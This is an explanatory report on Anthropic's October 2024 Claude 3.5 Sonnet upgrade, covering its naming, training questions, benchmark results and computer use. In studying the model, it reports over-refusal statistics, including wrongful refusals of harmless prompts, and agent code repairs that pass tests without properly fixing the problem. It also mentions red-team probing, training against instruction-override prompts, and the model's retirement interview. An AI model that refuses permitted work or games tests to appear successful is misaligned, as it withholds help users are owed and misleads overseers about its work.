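# The October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet: a capability jump under an unchanged name

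## Two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the name of two large language models that Anthropic, an American AI company, released in 2024. A large language model is a program that has learned the patterns of human writing from a large body of text. Anthropic sells its models, under the name Claude, as assistants that answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. It released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June and the second on 22 October. Anthropic called the second an upgraded version but kept the same name. This report calls the two the June model and the October model.

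The October model solved many more programming tasks than the June model, and it could operate a computer from screenshots, which Anthropic had not offered before. Anthropic and two government institutes tested it before release, even though it had the same name as the model people had already been using for four months.

In the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "Sonnet" marks the model's size and "3.5" its generation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that the company names its models after forms of writing: Haiku for the small, fast and cheap one, Sonnet for the middle one, and Opus for the largest. Each generation is supposed to give more intelligence for the same cost and speed, and the June model did so. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that it outperformed Claude 3 Opus,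 the company's previous best model, while running faster and costing less.

### What Anthropic kept and what it changed

Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for both models. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Anthropic stressed in its announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), that the speed was also the same. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the October release gives April 2024 as the knowledge cutoff for both models, meaning that neither had seen training text from after that date.

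The upgraded model succeeded on 49.0% of tasks in a widely used test of software repair, up from 33.4% for the original. Developers could also now connect the model to a computer and have it move the cursor, click and type.

Anthropic also reported changes in how often the model refused requests. On toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the October model refused 89.2%, down from 96.4% for the June model. Wrongful refusals of harmless prompts from the same collection fell from 11.0% to 5.3%, but on XSTest, another test of wrongful refusals, they rose from 1.7% to 4.3%.

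### Terms for training and testing

Developers train a model like this in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. Given "The capital of France is", it should learn to rate "Paris" as very likely. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this stage uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Pretraining produces a set of numbers, called weights, which hold everything the model has learned.

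All later training is called post-training. In one common form, people compare two answers to the same question, and the training shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. In another, the model attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as writing code that must pass a test, and the training reinforces the attempts that succeed. It is hard to change one behaviour through post-training without changing others. Amodei gave the example of an older Sonnet that said "certainly" too often. He said that a developer who trains the model to say it less will change a hundred other things as well.

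Developers care about snapshots, the fixed sets of weights that Anthropic serves, each under its own label. If Anthropic had trained the June model for one more afternoon, the result would have been another snapshot, and it might have answered some prompts differently.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. SWE-bench Verified, the software test mentioned above, takes real fault reports from public programming projects and requires the model to fix the faults. The model works as an agent, which means it runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. In a typical run described by Anthropic, the model receives a report of a crash and writes a short program to reproduce it. It searches the project's files, edits some of them and runs its program again, continuing until it judges the fault fixed. The benchmark then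 runs tests that the model has not seen.

A language model only produces text, so other software has to pass its commands to a computer and return the output. This software, together with its prompts and tools, is called the scaffold. The entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the October model as having no scaffold of its own. Anthropic shared some demonstration code for computer use, and developers had to build the rest. A score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so two laboratories can test the same snapshot and get different results.

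Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the best a model can do. Beth Barnes leads METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) gave examples of failures that testers can find just by reading the record of a run, such as the model refusing on ethical grounds, expecting another format, or handing in its work far too early without checking it. A small change to the prompt or scaffold can then raise the score a great deal. Her team also improved results a lot by replacing one long attempt at a task with many half-hour attempts and keeping the best. Barnes acknowledged that testers can never be sure they have found everything, so a low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than a weak model.

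Scores also vary by chance, mostly because a benchmark includes only a sample of the possible tasks. The standard error measures this variation. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is roughly the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 40% to 60%. With 500 tasks and the same success rate, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points.

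Anthropic reported that the October model succeeded on 54.2% of one small group of computer tasks when it had 15 steps, and on only 41.7% when it had 50 steps and a better prompt. These changes should not make a model worse, but the confidence intervals were 34.3% to 74.1% with 15 steps and 22.0% to 61.4% with 50, so chance alone could explain the drop.

### Did both models come from one pretrained base?

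The public evidence does not show whether Anthropic made the October upgrade by applying new post-training to the pretrained model behind the June release or by pretraining again. New post-training alone would probably have needed little extra computing power, while pretraining again would have needed much more. The difference matters for any rule based on training compute.

The shared knowledge cutoff is the best-known clue. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic announced on the same day as the October model, had a cutoff of July 2024. Anthropic evidently had newer text by then, and one would expect it to use that text in a Sonnet pretrained from scratch over the summer. But a cutoff dates only the data, so Anthropic could have pretrained a second model on the same text with better methods, or continued pretraining the first without newer text.

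The models' matching price and speed are also consistent with a shared pretrained base, since price and speed both depend heavily on a model's size. But when Amodei was asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast why the October model was not "3.6", he said that a company that improves its pretraining can soon make a better pretrained model of the same size and shape as the last. Two separately pretrained Sonnets could therefore cost the same to run.

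A later remark suggests that the two models share a base. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, that no larger or more expensive model had been involved, and that the training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, noted that he had not seen these details before. Those dates put the training at roughly January to April 2024, which is consistent with the cutoff. If Amodei meant the October model, its main training run ended before the June model was released, which makes a shared base very likely.

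It is not clear that he meant the October model, because the essay never distinguishes between the two. Elsewhere he says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so there he must mean the June model. But he also writes, in the present tense, that "Sonnet" remains ahead of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in November and December 2024. This suggests he meant the version available when he wrote the essay.

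The most direct statement is evidence against a shared base. Asked why the new Sonnet 3.5 was so much better at programming, Amodei answered that the gains were "across the board": "It's in the pre-training, it's in the post-training". Taken literally, this means the October model had different pretraining. But he was speaking loosely. He had just been praising the June model, and he went on to describe progress from 3% to about 50% on a coding benchmark, which began well before the June model's 33.4%. He may well have been describing the whole run of Claude models up to October.

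In its model cards, Anthropic attributed the October model's stronger results in risky subjects to "improvements in training and elicitation techniques", but did not say which stage of training it had improved. The only specific measure it reported was training on hostile prompts to help the model resist attempts to override its instructions. Developers do this kind of training in post-training, but Anthropic may also have made other changes.

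It is still more likely that the two models share a base, judging mainly by the dates, but Anthropic has never confirmed it. The company also hasn't published the size of either model or the computing power it used for each, or explained what it did between June and October. The AI Agent Index lists the October model's development cost and compute as "Unknown".

### How the name worked in practice

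Most businesses reach Claude through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Every request has to name a model, and Anthropic gave the two models different API names, each ending in a date. Amazon and Google, which resell Claude through their cloud services Bedrock and Vertex AI, used their own labels, which also included a version number. Anthropic's documentation from early 2025 listed the names as follows.

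| Where | June model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 | claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 |
| Anthropic API, moving alias | none | claude-3-5-sonnet-latest |
| Amazon Bedrock | anthropic.claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620-v1:0 | anthropic.claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022-v2:0 |
| Google Vertex AI | claude-3-5-sonnet-v1@20240620 | claude-3-5-sonnet-v2@20241022 |

A dated name, which programmers call a pinned version, always led to the same snapshot on every platform. A company whose software specified the 20 June model continued to receive it after 22 October, and could test the newer one before switching. The "latest" alias pointed to the newest snapshot, and Anthropic typically updated it within a week of a release. Software that used the alias could therefore behave differently even if no one changed its code. Anthropic recommended the alias for experiments and dated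 names for products in use.

The dated names were for programmers. Anthropic told everyone else, including people who used the Claude app, only that the upgraded model was available to all users from that day. Some users had already tried it. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that in the last day or two before release, Anthropic ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version so the company can compare it with the old one. People commented at the time that Claude had got a lot better. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never changed a model's weights without telling anyone, and its announcement of the October release is consistent with that. But because the name stayed the same, users had little indication that the model had changed.

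### "New", "v2" and "3.6"

People who needed to discuss both models, including Anthropic, had to invent labels. Anthropic called the October model "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" in its model card tables and later "Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2" in its documentation. The October announcement sometimes uses the name alone for the new model, as in the claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. A few paragraphs later, it uses "the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet" for the older one.

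The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested the October model before release, used a similar label, "Sonnet 3.5 (new)", throughout its report (US AISI, 2024). The research group Epoch AI used a date instead. Its database has a page titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* and tracks the June model separately. The date was the better choice because "new" would stop being true at the next release.

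In a talk dated 24 October 2024, two days after the upgrade, Barnes showed charts with results for both models. She interrupted her explanation of one chart to ask, "Anthropic, could you please fix your naming schemes?" She said the name had made the charts very confusing to label.

Ordinary users had the same trouble. Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, added the October model to its menu on the day of release (truell20, 2024, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet updated, and Claude 3.5 Haiku soon*). In another thread on Cursor's forum, which drew more than 1,700 views, a user asked whether to choose "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022" or "claude-3.5-sonnet". A third thread, from 28 October, was titled "New Claude 3.5 already worse?"

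Many people called the October model "3.6". The name was unofficial, but it was short and clearly distinguished the model from the June version.

### Anthropic's explanation, and the names that followed

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei gave several reasons why version numbers fit language models badly. Anthropic devised its scheme when most of the work was in pretraining, so it could train models of several sizes together and give them all one number. That broke down once some sizes took much longer to train than others, and once the company could improve a model without changing its size. Models also differ in speed, cost and manner, so one is seldom just a later edition of another, as it would be with ordinary software. He thought no company had worked out naming. Later in the conversation he conceded that Anthropic "should have had a better name" for this release.

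His reasons explain why a version number is a poor guide to how two models differ, but not why Anthropic gave the October model no new number. Even an arbitrary one would have let people tell which model they were discussing. Anthropic did change the number four months later, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 at the same price as its two predecessors. Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, explained that the company skipped 3.6 because its users had already given that number to the October model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this as permission, and announced in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* that he would write "Sonnet 3.6" from then on.

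Anthropic eventually did the same, though by then it was withdrawing both models. According to *Model deprecations*, its running list of withdrawals, the company gave notice for the pair on 13 August 2025 and retired them on 28 October 2025, after which requests for either one failed. A week later, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also described a trial in which staff interviewed "Claude Sonnet 3.6" about its retirement. The model gave mostly neutral answers, and one of its requests was that Anthropic make such interviews standard procedure.

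The name remained ambiguous after Anthropic retired both models. Partners set their own retirement dates, and GitHub dropped the model from its coding assistant Copilot on 10 November 2025. GitHub's notice, *Claude Sonnet 3.5 deprecated, Claude Haiku 4.5 available in Copilot Free* (2025), listed it simply as "Claude Sonnet 3.5". Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models also hampers research. Outsiders can no longer run new comparisons of the two Sonnets through its API.

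In 2026, starting with the 4.6 generation, Anthropic stopped putting dates in API names. A name such as "claude-sonnet-5-5" now refers to a pinned snapshot, although it looks like the old moving alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and an updated version gets a new one. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, all current in December 2026, are separate entries on its list of models. Under this rule, the October model could not have shared an API name with the June model. It would also have needed a new version number, because the API name now follows the public one.

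The guarantee covers the weights, but Anthropic may still change the software around them, including the safety filters and the code that picks each word from the model's predictions. Anthropic warns that such changes occasionally alter a model's behaviour slightly while its name stays the same.

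## How much better the October model was at coding and tool tasks

The October model's largest published gain was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. It also improved at customer-service tasks that require software tools. It gained less on most tests that a model answers in a single reply, and it did worse than the June model on a few measures.

### One task, from report to grade

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified began as a request or bug report on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Django's login function needlessly searched the database for a user even when it had received no username. A programmer fixed this by adding two lines that make the function stop immediately if the username or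 password is missing.

An agent attempting this task gets the text of the report and a copy of Django from just before the fix. It has to find the login function and change the code without seeing the programmer's two lines. The benchmark software then runs two groups of hidden tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. Tests in the second group passed before and must still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. If any test fails, the task counts as unsolved.

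Anthropic published the scaffold behind its 49.0% score, which consisted of a prompt with a suggested approach, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model chose its own order of work and could continue until it reached its 200,000-token context limit. Anthropic's engineers also designed the tools to prevent some easy mistakes. Models sometimes gave the wrong path to a file after moving to another folder, so the editing tool accepted only full paths. To change a file, the model had to give the old text and its replacement, and the tool made the change only if the old text appeared exactly once. The successful run that Anthropic described took 12 steps, but many others took hundreds.

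Anthropic seems to have run both models with this scaffold, since it was used for all the models shown in the chart of results, according to the caption. But Anthropic had optimised the scaffold for the October model. A scaffold optimised for the June model might have raised its score above 33.4%, and Anthropic did not report trying one.

The choice of scaffold can matter almost as much as the choice of model. Princeton University's HAL team, which runs agents on public benchmarks, reports a score of 38.0% for the October model on its leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified*. That is 11 points below Anthropic's figure for the same model, while Anthropic's own scores for the June and October models differ by 15.6 points. Comparing the HAL team's October score with Anthropic's June score would make the upgrade look like a gain of less than five points.

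### From 167 problems to 245

The June model's score of 33.4% means it solved 167 of the 500 problems, and the October model's 49.0% means it solved 245, a gain of 78 problems, or 15.6 points. By the formula in the previous section, the standard error is about 2.11 points for the June score and 2.24 for the October score. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 3.1 points here. The gain is about five times that. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

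The two scores are not independent, because both models attempted the same problems. A problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the difference between the scores varies less by chance than the formula assumes. If the October model solved all 167 problems that the June model solved and 78 more, the standard error would be only about 1.6 points. But nearly half the problems come from Django, and a model that is good with Django gains on many of them together, so the 500 problems provide less information than 500 unrelated ones would. Even if this doubled the formula's standard error, the gain would still be about two and a half times the doubled figure, and chance would remain an unlikely explanation.

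This calculation covers only problems like those in the benchmark, which are a narrow selection. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that all of them come from 12 Python projects, with over 80% from just five. Half the problems were reported in 2020 or earlier. The people who checked the benchmark estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could fix 39% of the problems within 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. Programmers also design new features and interpret vague requests, often working in private code that no model has seen.

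Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects apply. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 repairs written by AI agents. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code. Without knowing which repairs came from people, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had adopted, so METR scaled the agents' results to allow for that strictness. Even then, the agents scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests.

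METR's study covered the June model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not the October model, which came between them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than the June model, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its repair passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Some of the October model's 78 extra solutions may have had the same defect. METR pointed out that its agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually gets to revise.

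### Customer service and pass^k

TAU-bench, built at the software company Sierra, measures how well an agent deals with customers while following a company's rules (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024). A second language model plays the customer. In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The ticket is in basic economy, and the rules forbid changes to those tickets but allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent has to look up the reservation, refuse the change, and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

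The conversation can go many ways, but at the end the benchmark software compares the company's database with the one correct final state. In some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts, such as the size of a refund.

A company that handles thousands of customers needs an agent that succeeds every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, there are six ways to pick two attempts, and both succeeded in three of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is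 50%.

An agent's pass^3, its chance of succeeding at a task three times in a row, depends on how its successes are spread across tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and has a pass^3 of about 42%. That figure assumes a 75% chance on every task. An agent that always solves half its tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is about 56%.

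The June model succeeded on 62.6% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and the October model on 69.2%. On the harder airline tasks, the rate rose from 36.0% to 46.0%. According to the results page in the benchmark's code repository, Sierra's *τ-bench* (2024), the chance of four successes in a row rose from 38.7% to 46.2% in retail and from 13.9% to 22.5% in airline. The October model's retail figure would have been only about 23% if it had had the same 69.2% chance on every task, so it evidently solved many of the tasks almost every time and others rarely.

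These gains are much less certain than the one on SWE-bench Verified, because TAU-bench has only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each gain is only about one standard error by the same formula as before. The formula overstates the uncertainty somewhat, since both models attempted the same tasks several times, but chance could still account for a good part of either gain. The retail score itself seems sound, because the HAL team's run, on its page *TAU-bench Retail*, gave the October model 68.7%.

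The airline results are also weak evidence because an agent can pass many of the tasks by leaving the database alone, for instance when the rules forbid what the customer wants. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, which is more than the June model scored, and 6% on the retail tasks. The HAL team's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory rules.

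### The other tests

The score on Anthropic's own coding test also rose, from 64% to 78%. According to Anthropic's June description, the model is given a description of a bug fix or new feature and must add it to an open-source project, usually by changing three or four files but sometimes as many as twenty. Hidden tests check the result, as in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic did not publish the number of problems, so outsiders cannot calculate a standard error. It had already reported the 64% in June and may not have retested the older model.

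Most of the other tests in Anthropic's model card consist of questions that the model answers in one reply. The table shows some of them beside the multi-step tests. A model that already scores 90% cannot gain 15 points, so the last column gives the share of the June model's failures that the October model eliminated.

| Test | Task | June model | October model | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
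| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software, many steps | 33.4% | 49.0% | 23% |
| Anthropic's coding test | Extend or repair software, many steps | 64% | 78% | 39% |
| TAU-bench retail | Serve a customer, many steps | 62.6% | 69.2% | 18% |
| TAU-bench airline | Serve a customer, many steps | 36.0% | 46.0% | 16% |
| HumanEval | Write one short Python function | 92.0% | 93.7% | 21% |
| MATH | Solve a competition problem | 71.1% | 78.3% | 25% |
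| AIME 2024 | Solve a harder competition problem | 9.6% | 16.0% | 7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer a graduate-level science question | 59.4% | 65.0% | 14% |
| MMLU | Answer a general-knowledge question | 90.4% | 90.5% | 1% |

The MMLU scores are for prompts that contained five worked examples and let the model reason in writing before it answered. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a rise of 1.7 points means the October model solved about three more. The AIME is an American school competition whose two 2024 papers contain 30 problems. The October model solved about five of them on average, and the earlier model about three.

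Scores on the multi-step coding tests rose most in percentage points. Measured by the percentage fall in failures, however, MATH and HumanEval improved about as much as SWE-bench Verified. Knowledge scores clearly improved least, which fits the two models' shared knowledge cutoff, since the October model had no newer text to learn from.

Human raters noticed little difference in coding. Anthropic had people chat with both models and choose the better answers. They preferred the October model's coding answers 52% of the time, where 50% means no preference. Its lead was larger in work with documents (61%), creative writing (58%) and tasks with images (57%). Raters in a chat mostly judge one answer at a time, and the June model already wrote good short pieces of code. They did not see either model search a large project, run its own code and recover from a mistake.

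### Why long coding tasks gained most

One explanation is that small improvements compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes 12 steps, as in Anthropic's example, and one wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 91.3% of the time finishes about a third of its tasks. At 94.2%, it finishes nearly half. A gain of three points per step could therefore produce the whole rise on SWE-bench Verified, but it would look modest in a test of single replies.

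This is only an illustration, because real agents can undo their mistakes. The October model was also better at recovering from them. When Anthropic read through its attempts, it found that the model corrected itself more often than older models did and tried different solutions where they tended to get stuck on the same mistake.

The results of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that repairing software depends on more than accuracy at each step. Haiku was weaker than the June Sonnet in single replies, scoring 88.1% against 92.0% on HumanEval and 41.6% against 59.4% on GPQA. But it solved more of SWE-bench Verified, 40.6% against 33.4%, and more of Anthropic's coding test, 74% against 64%.

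Haiku stayed well behind the June model on TAU-bench, with 51.0% in retail and 22.8% in the airline tasks, so it had not become better at long tasks in general either. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic gave both new models more training on long coding tasks in particular. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and a scaffold that happened to suit the newer models could account for part of the pattern.

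### What got worse

Anthropic's model card lists several exceptions to the "across-the-board improvements" the company announced over the June model. On DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, the score fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, although raters preferred the October model for document work. Raters slightly preferred the June model in languages other than English and on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, where the October model won 48% of comparisons.

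The larger changes were in refusals. The October model answered 10.8% of toxic prompts, about three times the June model's 3.6%, and wrongly refused half as many ordinary chats. Both changes would follow if Anthropic had simply made the model more willing to answer. Many users would welcome that, but it trades fewer wrong refusals for more answers to toxic prompts.

Wrong refusals rose on XSTest, a test made up largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Greater readiness to answer does not explain the rise, but chance could, because the test has only 250 of these questions and the rise amounts to six or seven more refusals.

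A model can also answer a toxic prompt harmlessly. Anthropic's safety testers tried to draw harmful answers from the model in 14 areas and six languages, and found slightly lower rates of harm than for the June model. The company published no figures for that comparison, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the drop in refusals.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

When Anthropic released the October model, no model had solved half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI, which had created the Verified set in 2024, stopped reporting results on it, citing faulty tests and leaked answers.

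OpenAI had engineers check 138 problems for faulty tests, choosing ones that its o3 model could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which make up 16% of the benchmark. In one, the hidden tests call a new function by a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix fails unless the agent happens to choose the same name. Other tests check for fixes to additional bugs that the report leaves out. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of problems were invalid, after checking 40 that the leading agents had all failed. OpenAI's engineers checked more problems and counted tests as faulty that a more lenient reviewer might accept.

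The leaked answers are a more serious problem for comparing models. The projects in the benchmark are public, so their code and repairs end up in training data. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem texts. Given a short hint about the Django login task, GPT-5.2 produced the programmer's exact condition for stopping early. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which the models could not see the project's files. Every model tested showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall details of the repair or its tests for more than 18%.

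Other testers have kept the benchmark, with precautions. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the problems for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect ones out of its headline scores. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also rebuilt its scaffold and test environment in February 2026 and raised its token limits, which significantly improved existing models' scores. OpenAI at first advised developers to move to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were also broken.

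These findings cast more doubt on the October model's score of 49.0% than on its 15.6-point lead. A problem that no model can pass lowers both scores and narrows the gap between them. If neither Sonnet solved any of OpenAI's 82 faulty problems, their success rates on the remaining 418 were about 40% and 59%, a wider gap than the published one.

Leaked answers could have raised both models' scores, but they could explain the October model's lead only if it had seen more of them or made better use of them. The two models had the same knowledge cutoff, and if they also shared a pretrained base, they had seen the same repairs in pretraining. Anthropic could still have used some of these public projects in the October model's later training. OpenAI's experiment cannot show whether leaked answers explain the lead, because it tested models from late 2025 and neither version of Sonnet. Anthropic's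 own coding test provides only limited evidence against that explanation, because its problems also came from public projects.

OpenAI's criticism was mainly about scores near 80%, where many of the remaining problems are faulty and a few remembered answers can decide which model leads. It still thinks the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress in its early days. In October 2024, both Sonnets were failing at least half the problems, most of which OpenAI has never found to be faulty, so a better model could still score much higher. The October model was very probably much better at fixing bugs in well-known Python projects. Measuring how much of that advantage carried over to other work requires tests with different tasks, such as those the US and UK institutes ran before its release.

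## Computer use: how it worked and how well

In the coding and customer-service tests, the model used tools that accept text commands. Computer use let the October model also work with ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic offered computer use to developers as a public beta and warned that it was experimental and prone to errors.

### The loop

Developers had to supply the computer as well as the scaffold, as Willison explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024). The work then went round in a loop:

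1. The developer's software sent the model a goal in plain words and a screenshot, which is a still picture of the screen.
2. The model sent back a command, such as typing some text or clicking at a point. It gave the point as two numbers, counting the pixels (the dots that make up the picture) across and down.
3. The developer's software carried out the command on the computer.
4. The software sent a new screenshot, and the model chose its next command or stopped.

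In an example from Anthropic's model card, a user had three browser tabs open: a spreadsheet of vendors, a vendor registration form, and a search portal. The user asked the model to fill in and submit the form for one company after another, and to look in the portal for anything missing from the spreadsheet. The model first went to the form and read its fields to see which details were needed. The spreadsheet had no email addresses, so the model opened the portal and looked up the first vendor. The search result contained all the missing details, and the model returned to the form and filled it in field by field.

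Computer use was slow partly because each form field could take two commands, one to click on it and one to type. A form with ten fields could therefore take twenty passes through the loop.

In instructions that Willison reprinted, Anthropic told the model to check a screenshot before moving the cursor and to aim for the centre of a button, not its edge. If a program did not open after a click, the model was to take another screenshot, since the program might still be loading. Anthropic also advised developers against sending screenshots larger than about 1280 by 800 pixels, because of problems with resizing. If software shrinks a screenshot before the model sees it, a point that is correct in the smaller image can be wrong on the real screen.

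### What Anthropic trained the model to do

The June model could already interpret images and call software tools. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the critical addition was training the model to count pixels accurately, without which it could not aim the mouse. The company compared the difficulty to the trouble language models have counting the letters in a word.

Anthropic trained the model on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no internet access during training. The company's researchers were surprised by how quickly the model generalised. It could turn a written request into steps and carry them out, and it often tried again when something blocked it.

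Anthropic did not publish a full list of the programs it trained the model on, or figures comparing the model's success on those programs with its success on others. The evidence on how far the training carried over comes from a public benchmark that used a wider range of software.

### The skill and the API

Anthropic launched a new skill and a new API together under the name "computer use". The skill is in the model's weights. Willison considered the skill the model's most important new feature because earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give the coordinates of a point in a screenshot.

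The API, which is software around the model, gave developers a ready-made tool with a fixed set of mouse and keyboard commands, along with the instructions about clicking. The AI Agent Index notes that the model could also read and write files through typed commands on a command line.

The October model's ability to find the right point on a screen came from the change in its weights. Anthropic's ready-made tool made computer use easier to set up, but developers could have used the new skill without it. They could also have built a similar tool for the June model, which accepted images too, but many of that model's clicks would probably have missed.

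### OSWorld

Anthropic measured computer use with OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected most of the tasks from forums, tutorials and their own experience. The tasks use common free programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. In one task, the user has a presentation open and asks the model to duplicate the last two slides.

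A script checks the computer's final state, not the steps the agent took to reach it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks the browser's stored data. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature the user wants, and the agent passes these only if it reports that the task can't be done.

For comparison, Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who had not used the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds. Agents normally get 15 steps, which the researchers judged enough for most tasks.

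OSWorld can also give agents an accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons and other items on the screen with their positions, so that they do not need to find those items in a screenshot. In the original experiments, the best agent with only this list scored 12.24%, while the best with only screenshots scored 5.80%. Anthropic used only screenshots. Xie and colleagues considered relying on screenshots alone the right long-term goal, because some software does not provide a usable list.

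### From 55 tasks to 81

The October model scored 14.9% with the standard 15 steps, completing 55 tasks. The next-best system using only screenshots had scored 7.8%, according to Anthropic's announcement. *Claude Controls Computers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies that system as Cradle.

Anthropic then improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps, and the score rose to 22.0%, or 81 tasks. The 7.1-point gain is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Anthropic did not report how much of the gain came from the new prompt and how much from the new step limit.

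Results varied widely by category. The table gives Anthropic's scores, their 95% confidence intervals, and the number of tasks the percentages imply.

| Category | Tasks | 15 steps | 50 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 54.2% (34.3–74.1) | 41.7% (22.0–61.4) | 75.0% |
| Office programs | 117 | 7.7% (2.9–12.5) | 17.9% (11.0–24.8) | 71.8% |
| Browser, email and video | 78 | 16.7% (8.4–25.0) | 24.4% (14.9–33.9) | 70.5% |
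| Code and image editors | 49 | 24.5% (12.5–36.5) | 40.8% (27.0–54.6) | 73.5% |
| Several programs together | 101 | 7.9% (2.6–13.2) | 10.9% (4.9–17.0) | 73.3% |
| All | 369 | 14.9% (11.3–18.5) | 22.0% (17.8–26.2) | 72.4% |

With 50 steps and the better prompt, the model completed only three fewer operating-system tasks, but it completed more tasks in every other category.

People did about equally well in every category. The model did best on operating-system tasks, many of which an agent can finish by typing commands, and much worse on tasks in office programs, where it often had to find small targets such as spreadsheet cells. Xie and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier agents. Tasks that involved several programs were very hard for the October model even when it was allowed 50 steps.

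These scores are also the best evidence of how well the training carried over to other software. The model completed 20 of the 49 tasks in the code and image editors, which are far more complicated than a calculator. If Anthropic's training programs were all as simple as the two it named, the model had learned something general about operating a computer through its screen, though not enough to be reliable in any category.

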